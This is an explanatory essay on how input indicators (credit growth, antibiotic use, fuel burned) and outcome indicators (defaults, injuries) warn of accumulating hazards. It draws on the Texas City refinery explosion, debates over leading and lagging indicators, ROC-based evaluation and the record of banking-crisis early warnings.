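# Input indicators and outcome indicators as warnings of hazards that accumulate

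## What is the difference between an input indicator and an outcome indicator?

An input indicator measures what drives a hazard, and an outcome indicator measures harm that has already happened. Either can be used to warn of hazards that build up over years through many small additions, none of which does noticeable damage alone. Households borrow a little more, for example, or doctors prescribe another course of antibiotics, or power stations burn another shipload of coal. For debt, the usual input indicator is credit growth and the usual outcome indicator is defaults. For antibiotic resistance, they are the quantity of antibiotics people consume and the number of infections that resist them, and for climate change, they are fuel burned and temperature. People who monitor AI systems can count the systems in use and the actions those systems take, or they can count the incidents in which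 something went wrong.

### From driver to harm

Input indicators measure the start of a causal chain, and outcome indicators measure the end. The chain begins when a driver (lending, prescribing, burning fuel) adds to a stock, which is whatever has built up and not yet gone away (outstanding debt, resistant bacteria in circulation, carbon dioxide in the air). The stock puts pressure on a safeguard, such as the capital a bank holds against losses or the second drug a doctor turns to when the first one fails. When the safeguard fails, harm follows. Measures of the stock, such as total debt relative to national income, fall between input and outcome indicators, as do measures of how well the safeguards are holding. Temperature is harder to classify because warming comes before most of the damage it does through floods and failed harvests. It still belongs with the outcomes, because the change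 has already happened by the time thermometers register it.

A simple model shows why it matters where on the chain a monitor looks. Next period's stock equals this period's stock, less a fraction lost, plus the new input:

S(t+1) = S(t) − d × S(t) + I(t)

Here S is the stock and I is the input, which is a flow: an amount added in each period. The fraction d drains away each period, as borrowers repay or as oceans and forests take up carbon dioxide. Harm depends on the stock some time earlier:

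H(t) = k × S(t − L)

L is the delay before the stock causes harm, and k is the harm per unit of stock, which is small when safeguards are strong.

Suppose the stock has stayed at 100 for years, losing a tenth each period while an input of 10 replaces the loss. Every 10 units of stock cause one unit of harm two periods later. In period 1 the input jumps to 30, and the stock becomes 100 − 10 + 30 = 120. In period 2 the input peaks at 40, and the stock becomes 120 − 12 + 40 = 148. In period 3 the input drops back to 30, but the stock loses only 14.8, so it grows to 163.2. In period 4 the input is 20, half its peak, and the stock still rises slightly, to 166.9. Losses don't exceed additions until period 5, when the input is back at 10.

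| Period | New input | Stock at start of period | Harm during period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 100.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 40 | 120.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 30 | 148.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 20 | 163.2 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 166.9 | 14.8 |
| 6 | 10 | 160.2 | 16.3 |
| 7 | 10 | 154.2 | 16.7 |
| 8 | 10 | 148.8 | 16.0 |

The input peaks in period 2, and the harm peaks in period 7. Someone who monitored only outcome data would see no change in periods 1 to 3, when the input was three or four times its old level. They would then see the harm increase for four periods while the input was falling or already back to normal.

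The harm lag is the time between exposure to a driver and the harm it causes. Here it is three periods, because the input takes one period to enter the stock and the stock takes two more to cause harm. Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm it warns of, so an alarm based on the input in period 1 would have a lead time of three periods. Whether that is long enough depends on the response time, which is the time between the warning and countermeasures taking effect.

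Suppose an authority stops the input completely at the end of period 4. Harm in periods 5, 6 and 7 is the same as in the table, then shrinks by a tenth each period. The total harm after period 4 is 198 units, compared with 42 units in the first four periods. Those 198 units are committed harm, which is harm that past inputs will still cause even if the inputs stop now. The smaller the fraction lost each period, the longer this harm continues.

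Real hazards are more complicated than this. Resistant bacteria multiply, so their stock can grow without any new prescribing. Debts can all go bad at once when a safeguard fails, so k may stay near zero for years and then jump. The second complication is the dangerous one for anyone relying on outcomes, because harm can stay low for a long time even as the stock becomes very large.

### Place in the chain and order in time

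Whether a measure is an input or an outcome indicator depends on its place in the causal chain, which someone who knows how the hazard works can determine in advance. Whether it is a leading or lagging indicator depends on timing, which can only be determined by looking at a record. A leading indicator tends to move before the harm does, while a lagging indicator moves with the harm or after it. People often use "leading indicator" to mean an input indicator and "lagging indicator" to mean an outcome indicator, although the terms describe different properties.

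The difference also depends on which harm is being considered. Rising temperature is an outcome of burning fuel, but it precedes much of the rise in sea level. Defaults by the weakest borrowers are already a harm, but they may come months before a banking crisis. An input indicator can fail to give advance warning if the harm follows the input quickly, or if the statistics take longer to appear than the harm does.

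Mazri (2024), in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, traces the terms "leading" and "lagging" to the economic study of business cycles, where an indicator is leading if economists expect it to anticipate a turning point, which is when a series changes direction. Economists largely agree on what a turning point is, but the engineers who adopted the terms for industrial safety did not agree on a reference point. Some measured "before" and "after" from an accident, others from the failure of a particular safeguard, and others from any change in an organisation that affects its safety.

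### Texas City

The best-documented argument about these terms followed an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005. According to the March 2007 final report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), operators restarting a unit after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours while none flowed out. The tower's level indicator showed the level falling as the tower overfilled. Liquid escaped through relief valves into an old vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. It shot out of the top and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

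BP's managers had been watching the refinery's recordable injury rate. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, points out in *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009) that before the explosion this rate was a third of the industry average. Safety, measured by recordable injuries, made up 10% of the workforce bonus, while cost-cutting made up 50%. In July 2004 the refinery reported a "best ever" injury rate to a visiting BP executive. According to a BP safety executive whom CSB cites, the company's leaders considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved.

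The plant could be dangerous and still have a low injury rate because most recordable injuries come from falls, trips and vehicle accidents. The industry calls preventing these accidents personal safety. It has little to do with process safety, which means keeping flammable and toxic material inside the pipes. Explosions are too rare to show up in an injury rate in an ordinary year, so the rate was a reasonable outcome indicator for personal safety but not for process safety.

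Figures on the right hazard existed. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007), written by a panel BP appointed after the accident, lists 399 escapes of material from containment at Texas City in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. CSB counted eight serious releases of flammable material from the same vent stack in the years before the disaster, none of which the refinery's owners had investigated. According to the site's own 2005 safety plan, the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

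Although the accident was sudden, the case also resembles the stock model, because disrepair built up in much of the equipment over years of cost-cutting. The harm lag affected managers' incentives. Consultants who surveyed the workforce in late 2004 observed that managers found it more acceptable to save on equipment upkeep than on personal safety, because the consequences might come later, when someone else was in charge.

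### The quarrel over the words

Baker and colleagues define lagging indicators as after-the-fact measures, such as escapes of material and failures of critical alarms, and object that they "only suggest corrective actions after an accident". Their leading indicators come from routine inspection and testing, such as the share of equipment overdue for inspection. In one passage they blame BP for relying on lagging indicators. Hopkins argues that injury rates failed at Texas City because they measured personal safety, not because they were lagging. He notes that the Baker panel's main recommendation on measurement was itself a lagging indicator, a combined count of fires, explosions, releases and process-related injuries.

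*Developing process safety indicators* (2006), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes the two kinds of indicator differently. It recommends one leading and one lagging indicator for each system of safeguards on a site, such as inspection and maintenance. The leading indicator reveals weaknesses during routine checks, and the lagging one reveals them after something has gone wrong, whether or not anyone was hurt. A measure is therefore leading or lagging in relation to a particular safeguard, not to the final disaster.

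Hopkins found that the guide was inconsistent with its own rule. He sorted three measures that a plant might keep on its alarms, first by the guide's formal definition, then by most of its worked examples, and then by its statement that leading indicators measure inputs and lagging indicators measure outcomes.

| Measure | By formal definition | By most examples | By input and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
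| Share of alarm tests done on schedule | Unclassified | Leading | Leading |
| Share of alarms that fail when tested | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| Number of alarms that fail in use | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

The word "input" can mislead because it refers to two different things. For HSE, inputs are the tests, inspections and training that maintain a safeguard, so more of them is better. Lending and fuel burning are also inputs, but they add to the hazard, so more of them is worse. People call both kinds "leading" because they come early in a causal chain, but a count of completed inspections doesn't show how much pressure the safeguard is under.

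Hopkins's practical rule was to choose events that are frequent enough to form a rate. An industry or a very large company can use its death rate, but a single site may go years without a death and needs to count something more common, such as leaks. A monitor should therefore count the failures closest to the harm that happen often enough to form a rate. Hopkins also saw a reason to distrust measures of safety activity once pay depends on them. A manager can in good conscience shorten a training course to get more people through it, whereas under-reporting equipment failures takes some dishonesty.

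Texas City's records partly support him. According to figures that Baker and colleagues obtained from BP, overdue inspections at the refinery fell from 2,105 in 2002 to 1,788 in 2004, while escapes of material rose by half. The totals are rough, since several classes of equipment have no figure for 2002, and 1,788 overdue inspections is still a worrying number. Even so, the leading indicator improved while the refinery became less safe, as the lagging indicator correctly showed. At another BP refinery, Cherry Point, the records showed almost no overdue inspections, but the panel doubted the figures because its technical consultants found so many problems with test intervals and record-keeping.

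*Safety Science* published Hopkins's paper in a special issue with replies from academics and practitioners. Reviewing the exchange fifteen years later, Mazri divides the respondents into those who defended the labels "leading" and "lagging" but disagreed about their meaning, and those who wanted to discuss something more useful, such as whether an indicator helps an organisation to learn. He concludes that the labels describe how someone uses a measure, so the same count can be a leading indicator for one department and a lagging indicator for another. That seems right, and it is a good reason to keep the question of causation separate from the question of timing.

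### Near misses

Near misses, in which a safeguard failed but serious harm did not follow, are the events that people most often classify sometimes as input indicators and sometimes as outcome indicators. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, classifies them using a four-tier scheme that follows an American Petroleum Institute standard. Under CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), Tier 1 covers the most serious events, including a process accident that kills a worker or a fire that costs the company $100,000 or more. Tier 2 covers less serious events, such as a fire costing between $2,500 and $100,000. Tier 3, which includes near misses, covers challenges to the safeguards, such as a relief valve that opens, an alarm that fails its test, or a leak too small for Tier 2. Tier 4 covers the quality of management and daily discipline.

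CCPS says a near miss could count as a lagging indicator because something has actually happened, but that many companies use near misses as a substitute for a leading indicator because a rise in them may precede something worse. Its definition of a near miss is broader than the one above, and includes both a safeguard working when needed and the discovery of a potentially unsafe situation.

Ian Travers (2016), who helped write the HSE guidance, argues in *Why a near-miss is never a leading indicator!* that a near miss is a lagging indicator because it is an unwanted outcome of a failed control. He says companies too easily dismiss near misses as good luck. For example, if the liquid in a storage tank rises above its planned level, the filling system has failed, even if the level is still below the first alarm. Recording that event gives the operator a chance to fix the problem before a later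 overfill in which the alarms may not work. Travers thinks the industry undervalues such lagging indicators, and that pursuing leading ones pushes companies to count obscure things of little value, such as attendance at training courses.

In an earlier HSE paper, *The Use of Process Safety Performance Indicators to Ensure the Effective Management*, Travers, Beckett and Carter (2008) advise setting a lagging indicator at the earliest detectable departure from normal running, so that it gives warning before anything leaks. They acknowledge that it doesn't show why the departure occurred, which is the purpose of the leading indicators. They also advise companies not to worry much about whether an indicator is called leading or lagging.

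Much of this disagreement goes away once someone names the harm. A near miss happens after a control fails and before the explosion that the control is meant to prevent, so it is a lagging indicator of the failure and may be a leading indicator of the explosion. The second link is uncertain because the tier scheme assumes that accidents form a pyramid, with many small events at the base and a few disasters at the top. The pyramid came from studies of ordinary workplace injuries, and Mazri points out that nobody has ever shown such a fixed proportion to hold for process safety. The number of reports can also mislead. CCPS notes that an early rise in reports after a company starts a near-miss programme is usually a good sign, because staff have begun to notice and report more.

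Leaks rose at the Texas City refinery before the explosion, but one disaster, examined afterwards, cannot show how often leaks rise without a disaster following. The National Academies' *Assessment of Other Metrics Potentially Applicable to Chemical Agent Disposal Facilities*, which reviews safety metrics at American plants that destroy chemical weapons, says that organisations should validate their leading metrics against outcomes but often don't. For credit growth, antibiotic consumption or a count of AI agents' actions, that means checking whether harm followed past signals.

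## What makes a warning early and reliable enough to act on?

An indicator that moved before past harms is still useless if it moved too late for anyone to respond, or if it moved just as often when no harm followed. Checking the record therefore means testing both timing and reliability. Even an indicator that passes both tests is worth acting on only if the harm the action is likely to prevent outweighs the action's drawbacks.

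### Lead time and response time

A warning is early enough if its lead time is longer than the response time. Response time is easy to underestimate because it includes everything that has to happen before a countermeasure works. Agencies take months to publish statistics, officials wait to see whether a trend lasts, and the law may entitle people to advance notice.

Bank regulators have specified these delays unusually clearly. In many countries they can impose a countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up during a credit boom and can draw on when losses arrive. Under the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), banks get up to a year's notice of an increase. The committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, concluded that an indicator should cross its threshold at least two to three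 years before a crisis. A late warning can be worse than none. Coudert and Idier (2017), who built a warning system for the euro area, argue that raising the buffer just before a crisis would add to the banks' difficulties.

Input indicators don't always give a warning early enough to act on. Denmark at first relied largely on credit indicators to decide when to raise its countercyclical capital buffer. It changed the system in 2017, partly because those indicators didn't show the build-up of risk until late in the cycle, when it might be too late to act, according to *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025), a joint report by the European Central Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board.

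How much a delay matters depends on how fast the driver is growing. Suppose a driver doubles every 6 months and causes harm 12 months later. Measuring either the driver or the harm takes 3 months, and a response takes another 9 months to work. In month 0, the driver passes a level, L, that worries the authority.

The harm caused at level L appears in month 12 and reaches the statistics in month 15. If the authority waits for those statistics, its response takes effect in month 24, when the driver has doubled four times, to 16L. If it bases its alarm on the driver itself, it learns in month 3 that the driver has passed L, and its response takes effect in month 12, when the driver has doubled twice, to 4L.

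In general, the driver's level when the response takes effect is:

L × 2^(D/T)

D is the total delay from when the driver passes L, and T is the doubling time. With the same delays but a doubling time of 20 years, the result is very different.

| Alarm set on | Total delay | Driver doubles every 6 months | Driver doubles every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver at level L | 12 months | 4L | 1.035L |
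| The harm caused at level L | 24 months | 16L | 1.07L |

With the slow driver, waiting for harm allows about 7% growth, which most authorities could tolerate. A two-year delay is therefore not short or long in itself, and the total delay has to be judged relative to the speed of growth.

An authority can make up for delay by setting its alarm lower. To have a response working by the time the fast driver reaches L, it would need an input alarm at L/4, or an outcome alarm that detects the harm caused at L/16. Harm that small may be impossible to tell apart from ordinary variation.

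The timing test also depends on what the response does. Suppose the harm becomes serious once the driver reaches 8L, which happens in month 18, so that serious harm arrives in month 30. The outcome alarm in month 15 has a lead time of 15 months, and a 9-month response started then takes effect in month 24. That is soon enough if the response protects people from the harm, as extra bank capital does. A response that works by stopping the driver would be too late, because the driver passed 8L six months earlier and stopping it can no longer prevent the serious harm. Such a response needs a lead time of at least 21 months, because the 12-month harm lag must be added to the 9-month response time. The input alarm's lead time of 27 months is enough for either kind of response.

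### Missed events and false alarms

For most indicators, someone has to choose a threshold above which the reading counts as a warning. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more events. *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, 2018) illustrates this with the credit-to-GDP gap in the United Kingdom, which is the difference between private debt, as a percentage of national income, and its long-run trend. With a threshold of 9 percentage points, the indicator gave warning in the three years before each of the two British crises in the data, which began in 1991 and 2007, but it also gave some false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms, but above 11.5 points the indicator misses the 2007 crisis. Lowering it below 9 only adds false alarms, because a threshold of 9 already catches both crises.

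The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of events correctly signalled against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. An indicator no better than chance follows the diagonal, because any threshold that catches half the events also signals in half the normal periods. A perfect indicator has a threshold that catches every event with no false alarms.

The area under this curve, the AUC, summarises the trade-off in one number, from 0.5 for an indicator no better than chance to 1 for a perfect one. It is also the probability that the indicator is higher in a randomly chosen period before a harmful event than in a randomly chosen normal period, with ties counting as half. For example, an indicator that can only be on or off, and is on before 80% of harmful events and in 20% of normal periods, has an AUC of 0.8. Its noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false alarm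 rate divided by the share of events correctly signalled, is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

The AUC is useful for comparing indicators, but it doesn't identify a threshold, and it counts performance at thresholds that nobody would use. Aldasoro and colleagues choose the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio among those that catch at least two thirds of crises. Without that minimum, an indicator that gave one correct signal in fifty years and no false ones would have a perfect ratio of zero, even if it had missed every other crisis.

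All these scores need a record of harmful events, and the events people most want to predict are rare. Aldasoro and colleagues had at most 30 banking crises for any indicator. When they compared indicators on the same data, they had 19, of which 12 belonged to the global financial crisis that began in 2007. If those 12 count as a single event, the comparison uses only eight events. The scores can't be calculated for a hazard that has not yet caused any recorded harm.

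### How often is a signal right?

Suppose the on-off indicator, which is on before 80% of crises and in 20% of normal periods, comes on today. The probability that a crisis follows also depends on the base rate, the share of all periods that come before a crisis, so it need not be 80%.

The same indicator gives a larger share of correct warnings when crises are more common. Suppose it is on in 80% of the periods that precede a crisis and in 20% of normal periods. If 10 out of 100 periods precede a crisis, it is on in 8 of those and in 18 of the 90 normal ones, so 8 of its 26 signals, or 31%, are correct. If 20 periods precede a crisis, it is on in 16 of those and in 16 of the 80 normal ones, so half of its signals are correct.

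| Share of periods before harm | Correct signals per 100 periods | False alarms per 100 periods | Chance that a signal is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 19.8 | 4% |
| 10% | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| 20% | 16 | 16 | 50% |

Dividing the odds of harm before a signal by the noise-to-signal ratio gives the odds after it, which is a quicker way to reach the same answers. With a base rate of 10%, the odds before the signal are 1 to 9. Dividing by a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.25 gives 4 to 9, a probability of 31%.

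A noise-to-signal ratio equals the number of false alarms per correct signal only if normal and pre-crisis periods are equally common. If 10% of periods are pre-crisis, a ratio of about 20% means nearly two false alarms for every correct signal. Aldasoro and colleagues mistakenly describe that ratio as "one false crisis call for every five correct ones".

The same article includes a more careful explanatory box, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, also published separately as *What do EWIs tell us?* (2018). EWIs are early warning indicators. The box explains that "66% of crises were preceded by a signal" doesn't mean that a signal brings a 66% chance of crisis. As a rule of thumb, the chance in the BIS data was around 50%. That figure doesn't follow exactly from the arithmetic above, because the BIS method counts a crisis as predicted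 if the indicator gave a signal at least once in the preceding three years.

If the base rate of crises is 10%, a signal that is wrong two times out of three is still informative, because the probability of a crisis triples when the signal is on and falls below 3% when it is off. Whether that is enough to act on depends on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a missed crisis.

### Timing, stability and ease of interpretation

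Drehmann and Juselius (2014), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, argue that indicators should be judged by how well they serve the decision a policymaker faces, not by statistical accuracy alone. Aldasoro and colleagues take three further requirements from that paper: timing, stability and ease of interpretation.

Timing needs to be assessed separately because the usual scores don't show how early a signal came. If an evaluation accepts any signal in the 24 months before a crisis, a signal one month ahead counts for as much as a signal a year ahead. *Some Policy Issues Regarding an Early Warning System* therefore reports the average number of months between each indicator's first signal and the crisis. Aldasoro and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their three-year window, since the final year would be too late for major preventive steps. An indicator could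 score well on their tests but signal too late for those steps.

A signal can also come too early. The credit-to-GDP gap tends to signal five to seven years before a crisis. Evaluations that use a three-year window count those early signals as false alarms, even if the indicator then stays on until the crisis arrives, so some of its apparent noise comes from the choice of window.

The more practical problem is keeping a countermeasure in place for that long. Drehmann and Juselius (2012) observe in an earlier draft, *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, that booms are popular because people are making money and more households can buy homes. Critics of restrictions argue that this time is different, and their pressure can weaken the policy before the danger arrives. Drehmann and Juselius look for signals one to five years ahead, although they admit that "too early" is hard to define. The burden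 of a restriction also grows with every year it stays in force.

Stability means that a signal should persist and not become less accurate as the harm approaches. House prices fail this requirement because they usually rise quickly during a boom, then slow down or fall shortly before the crisis. Someone watching at the time can't tell whether the slowdown is the usual prelude to a crisis or a welcome correction. Aldasoro and colleagues address this by checking whether house prices were far above trend at any point in the previous three years, instead of whether they are now.

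Any measure of a flow can have the same fault. In the stock model described earlier, the input was back to normal in period 5, but harm kept rising until period 7. An alarm based only on the current input would have switched off while harm was still rising. A measure of the stock, or an alarm that accounts for recent years, is safer.

A warning should be easy to interpret, because people tend to ignore signals they don't understand. Drehmann, Juselius and Quincy (2024), in *Aggregate debt servicing and the limit on private credit*, ask whether a policymaker should impose a costly measure because of a signal with no clear cause. The ratio of private debt to national income is hard to interpret because it rose for decades in many countries, partly for harmless reasons such as wider access to credit. A low fixed threshold would have produced almost constant warnings, while a high one would have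 missed the earlier crises. Subtracting a trend helps, but the result is most likely to mislead when the trend changes direction, which is often when policymakers most need accurate signals. Drehmann and colleagues prefer the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, because it is clear why a high value would be dangerous.

### When is it worth acting?

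The basic rule is to act when the probability of harm, multiplied by the harm that acting would avoid, exceeds the cost of acting:

p × A > C

Here p is the probability of harm given the signal, A is the harm avoided and C is the cost. Weather forecasters have used a version of this rule for decades. *GenCast* (2023), which describes a machine-learning weather model, cites work on it from 1952 and 1977. In a simple case from *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015), the forecast probability of rain is 10%. People should then take precautions only if these cost less than a tenth of the loss the rain would otherwise cause them, so the right decision can differ from person to person.

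The simplest weather models assume that precautions prevent the whole loss. In the 2012 draft, Drehmann and Juselius assume more realistically that extra bank capital reduces the cost of a crisis by some fraction. That fraction connects the rule to the timing test, because a late response avoids less harm. If the response comes after the harm has become unavoidable, A may be close to zero, and even a warning that is certain to be correct has little value.

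Suppose a harmful event costs 100 units and a response avoids half of that, so A is 50. The base rate of harm is 10%. When the on-off indicator is on, the probability of harm is 31%, so a response is worthwhile if it costs less than about 15 units. When the indicator is off, the probability is 2.7%, and the limit falls to about 1.4 units. The indicator is therefore useful for choosing when to use responses that cost between 1.4 and 15 units. Cheaper responses are worthwhile whether the indicator is on or off, while more expensive ones need a better warning.

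Suppose the authority could choose a lower threshold, at which the indicator is on before 95% of harmful events but also in 50% of normal periods. Only 17% of its signals would precede a harmful event. The table shows the net benefit over 100 periods, which is the harm avoided minus the cost of all responses, including those to false alarms.

| Cost of each response | Higher threshold (80% caught, 20% false alarm rate) | Lower threshold (95% caught, 50% false alarm rate) | Act in every period |
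|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140 | −70 | −500 |
| 2 | 348 | 366 | 300 |
| 0.4 | 390 | 453 | 460 |

When a response costs 10 units, the authority should use the higher threshold, because false alarms at the lower one would cost more than the extra warnings are worth. When a response costs 2 units, the lower threshold is better, despite its additional false alarms. When it costs 0.4, the authority should ignore the indicator and act in every period, which Drehmann and Juselius note amounts to setting a permanent minimum standard, such as a minimum capital requirement.

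Their draft also derives a formula for the best threshold. It lies where the slope of the ROC curve equals:

((1 − b) / b) × C / (A − C)

Here b is the base rate, and the slope is the gain in the share of events caught for each small increase in the false alarm rate. Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one raises the share of events caught by 15 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 30, which is a slope of 0.5. The formula gives a minimum slope of 2.25 when the cost is 10 and 0.38 when the cost is 2, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile only at the lower cost.

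No single score works for every user. *Predictability and economic value*, from the European weather forecasting centre ECMWF, shows that the value of a warning depends on the share of events caught, the false alarm rate, how common the event is and the user's own costs. Forecasters combine these in a measure called relative economic value, which is 0 for a warning no more useful than knowing the base rate and 1 for a perfect one. The higher threshold in the table scores 0.35 when a response costs 10. These values can overstate an indicator's usefulness. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) applies the measure to icy roads and cautions that its results are upper limits, because they assume each user has the best of the tested thresholds. An authority that has to fix its threshold in advance should expect a lower value.

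For many accumulating hazards, nobody knows A or C well. The 2012 draft cites simulations of banking policy in which reasonable assumptions justified anything from giving almost all the weight to missed crises to giving almost all of it to false alarms. The requirement to catch two thirds of crises is a convention used in place of known values. An authority can often gain more by finding a cheaper response than by refining the indicator.

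### Cheap and reversible responses

Disaster relief agencies apply this reasoning under the name forecast-based financing. An agency and local communities agree in advance which actions are worth taking once the forecast probability of a hazard such as a flood passes a threshold, and the money is released when it does. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre accepts that agencies will sometimes have "acted in vain", because over time failing to act early would cost more. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues (*Forecast-based financing*, 2014) note that each action has its own cost and preparation time. Handing out water purification tablets, for example, needs less certainty than evacuating a town.

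Reversibility matters because it limits the harm from acting on a false alarm. If an authority can withdraw a measure once the danger has passed, the harm lasts only while the measure is in force, rather than permanently.

European bank regulators have moved in this direction. At the end of 2019, after years of waiting for credit indicators to signal danger, the average countercyclical buffer in the EU was only 0.3% of banks' risk-weighted assets. Most member states had little or nothing to release when the pandemic began. The ECB and ESRB count 17 European countries that now require a buffer even when risks appear neither high nor low, usually between 0.5% and 2%. One of their main reasons was uncertainty about how to identify risk. Starting early also lets banks build capital gradually from profits, which is cheaper than issuing shares. Under the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital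 buffer (CCyB)*, increases need notice, but reductions take effect immediately.

The empty buffers show an advantage of standing protection, which can help against a shock that no indicator was designed to detect. They don't prove that the credit indicators had failed, because the pandemic was not a credit crisis.

A cheap first step can also shorten the response time for an expensive one. In the earlier example, the driver doubles every 6 months and the response takes 9 months. Suppose 6 of those 9 months are preparation that involves no commitment, such as drafting rules and training staff. The authority starts preparing when the noisy input alarm sounds in month 3, and finishes in month 9. It still waits for evidence of harm in month 15 before imposing the expensive measure, but the measure takes effect in month 18 instead of month 24, with the driver at 8L instead of 16L. If the input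 alarm was false, the authority loses only the cost of preparing.

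## Does credit growth warn of banking crises before defaults do?

Credit growth usually warns of banking crises several years before defaults do. Banking crises have a longer historical record than most accumulating hazards. In that record, private debt tends to grow unusually fast well before a crisis, whereas defaults rise at about the time the crisis begins. The warning is imprecise because many lending booms end without a crisis, and regulators can't tell during a boom how it will end.

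### Why defaults rise late

Few loans go bad in their first months, since the lender has only just checked that the borrower can pay. Defaults in any year therefore reflect lending decisions from earlier years, and a boom lengthens the delay. *Cuando el crédito se adelanta a las crisis* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, describes how banks gradually loosen their lending standards in long credit expansions. The extra lending pushes up property prices, which makes borrowers look safer because their collateral is worth more. A household that can't keep up its payments can sell its home at a profit or borrow against the higher value instead of defaulting. When lending slows, prices stop rising, refinancing becomes difficult, and weak loans made over several years go bad together.

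The usual measure of defaults, the share of a bank's loans that have gone bad, can fall while the bank is making loans that will later fail. New loans enter the total at once, but they don't count as bad until they fail. Suppose a bank has 1,000 units of loans, of which 20, or 2%, are bad. It expands by 20% a year for three years, to 1,728 units, and none of the 728 new units has had time to fail. If the old bad loans stay at 20, the ratio falls to 1.2%. Lending then stops growing, and 6% of the new loans fail. The ratio rises to 3.7%, although the bank had already made all of these loans when the ratio was 1.2%.

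Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, cite earlier research showing that bad loans across the banking system and credit spreads both predicted crises poorly. Spreads are the extra interest lenders charge for risk, and they tend to be low when lenders are confident. Giese, Andersen and colleagues, in *The credit-to-GDP gap and complementary indicators for macroprudential policy*, show that British lending spreads were low before 2007 and that the price of insuring bank debt against default rose sharply only as the crisis began.

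### Measuring a lending boom

Debt normally grows along with an economy, so a monitor has to decide how much growth is too much. The standard measure is the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the difference between the ratio of private debt to GDP and that ratio's long-run trend. Private debt here includes all the debt of households and non-financial companies, whoever lent the money. If that debt is 170% of GDP and the trend is 158%, the gap is 12 percentage points.

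Statisticians calculate the trend with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which separates slow movements in a series from fast ones. It finds the trend, τ, that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ [y(t) − τ(t)]² + λ × Σ [(τ(t+1) − τ(t)) − (τ(t) − τ(t−1))]²

Here y is the ratio of credit to GDP in each quarter. The first part of the sum grows when the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows when the trend changes slope. λ sets their relative weight. Economists usually set λ at 1,600 to study the business cycle in quarterly data. Credit cycles last about four times as long, and λ increases with the fourth power of the cycle's length, so λ for credit is 1,600 × 4⁴, or roughly 400,000, which makes the trend move very slowly.

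The trend for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter. The trend for the end of 1988, for example, excludes later data even if someone calculates it in 2008. The test therefore uses nearly the same information a regulator had at the time, although researchers usually work with revised statistics that weren't yet available.

Outstanding debt accumulates over many years, but subtracting a slow trend from the ratio of debt to GDP leaves mostly the growth of recent years. The resulting credit gap therefore behaves much like a measure of recent lending. Drehmann and Yetman (2021), in *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?*, found that the five-year change in the ratio predicted crises almost as well as the gap.

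The measure also has to cover all lending. *Total credit as an early warning indicator for systemic banking crises* (Drehmann, 2013) compared gaps based on total credit with gaps based on bank lending alone, using 33 crises in 39 economies. At a threshold of 10 points, the total credit gap predicted 70% of the crises and the bank lending gap 48%, with almost the same noise-to-signal ratio. In the United States, banks supplied only about 30% of private credit at the time.

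### The record across countries

Aldasoro and colleagues made the fullest comparison, covering 42 jurisdictions, in many cases from 1980 to mid-2017. The AUCs in this table come from the 19 crises for which they had data on every main indicator. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Indicator | 1 quarter before crisis | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
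| Credit-to-GDP gap | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Debt service ratio, all borrowers | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Debt service ratio, households | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Borrowing from abroad | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Property price gap | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The credit gap's score stayed between 0.75 and 0.81 in all twelve quarters. The debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, did slightly better in the last few quarters before a crisis and worse earlier, but the differences were not statistically significant. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis found the same order in 26 countries, where the credit gap was the best single indicator from five to two years before a crisis and the debt service ratio was the best closer to it.

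That order makes sense because lending comes before the burden of repayment. The debt service ratio also depends on interest rates, so it can signal trouble when debt has built up slowly and rates then rise. One practical weakness is that most countries don't collect figures on repayments, so statisticians have to estimate them from the amount of debt, its maturity and its interest rate.

Property prices predicted crises best about two years ahead and were uninformative in the final year, for the reason given earlier. They are more useful combined with debt, in a rule that counts a debt signal only if the property price gap exceeded 11 at some point in the previous three years. The next table compares each debt indicator alone, over its longest available record, with the combined rule.

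| Indicator | Threshold alone | Crises caught | Noise-to-signal ratio | Threshold with property prices | Crises caught | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 9.0 points | 80% | 25.7% | 4.0 points | 68% | 20.9% |
| Debt service ratio, all borrowers | 1.8 points | 68% | 22.4% | 0.4 points | 67% | 11.8% |
| Debt service ratio, households | 1.4 points | 68% | 18.7% | 0.5 points | 69% | 12.1% |

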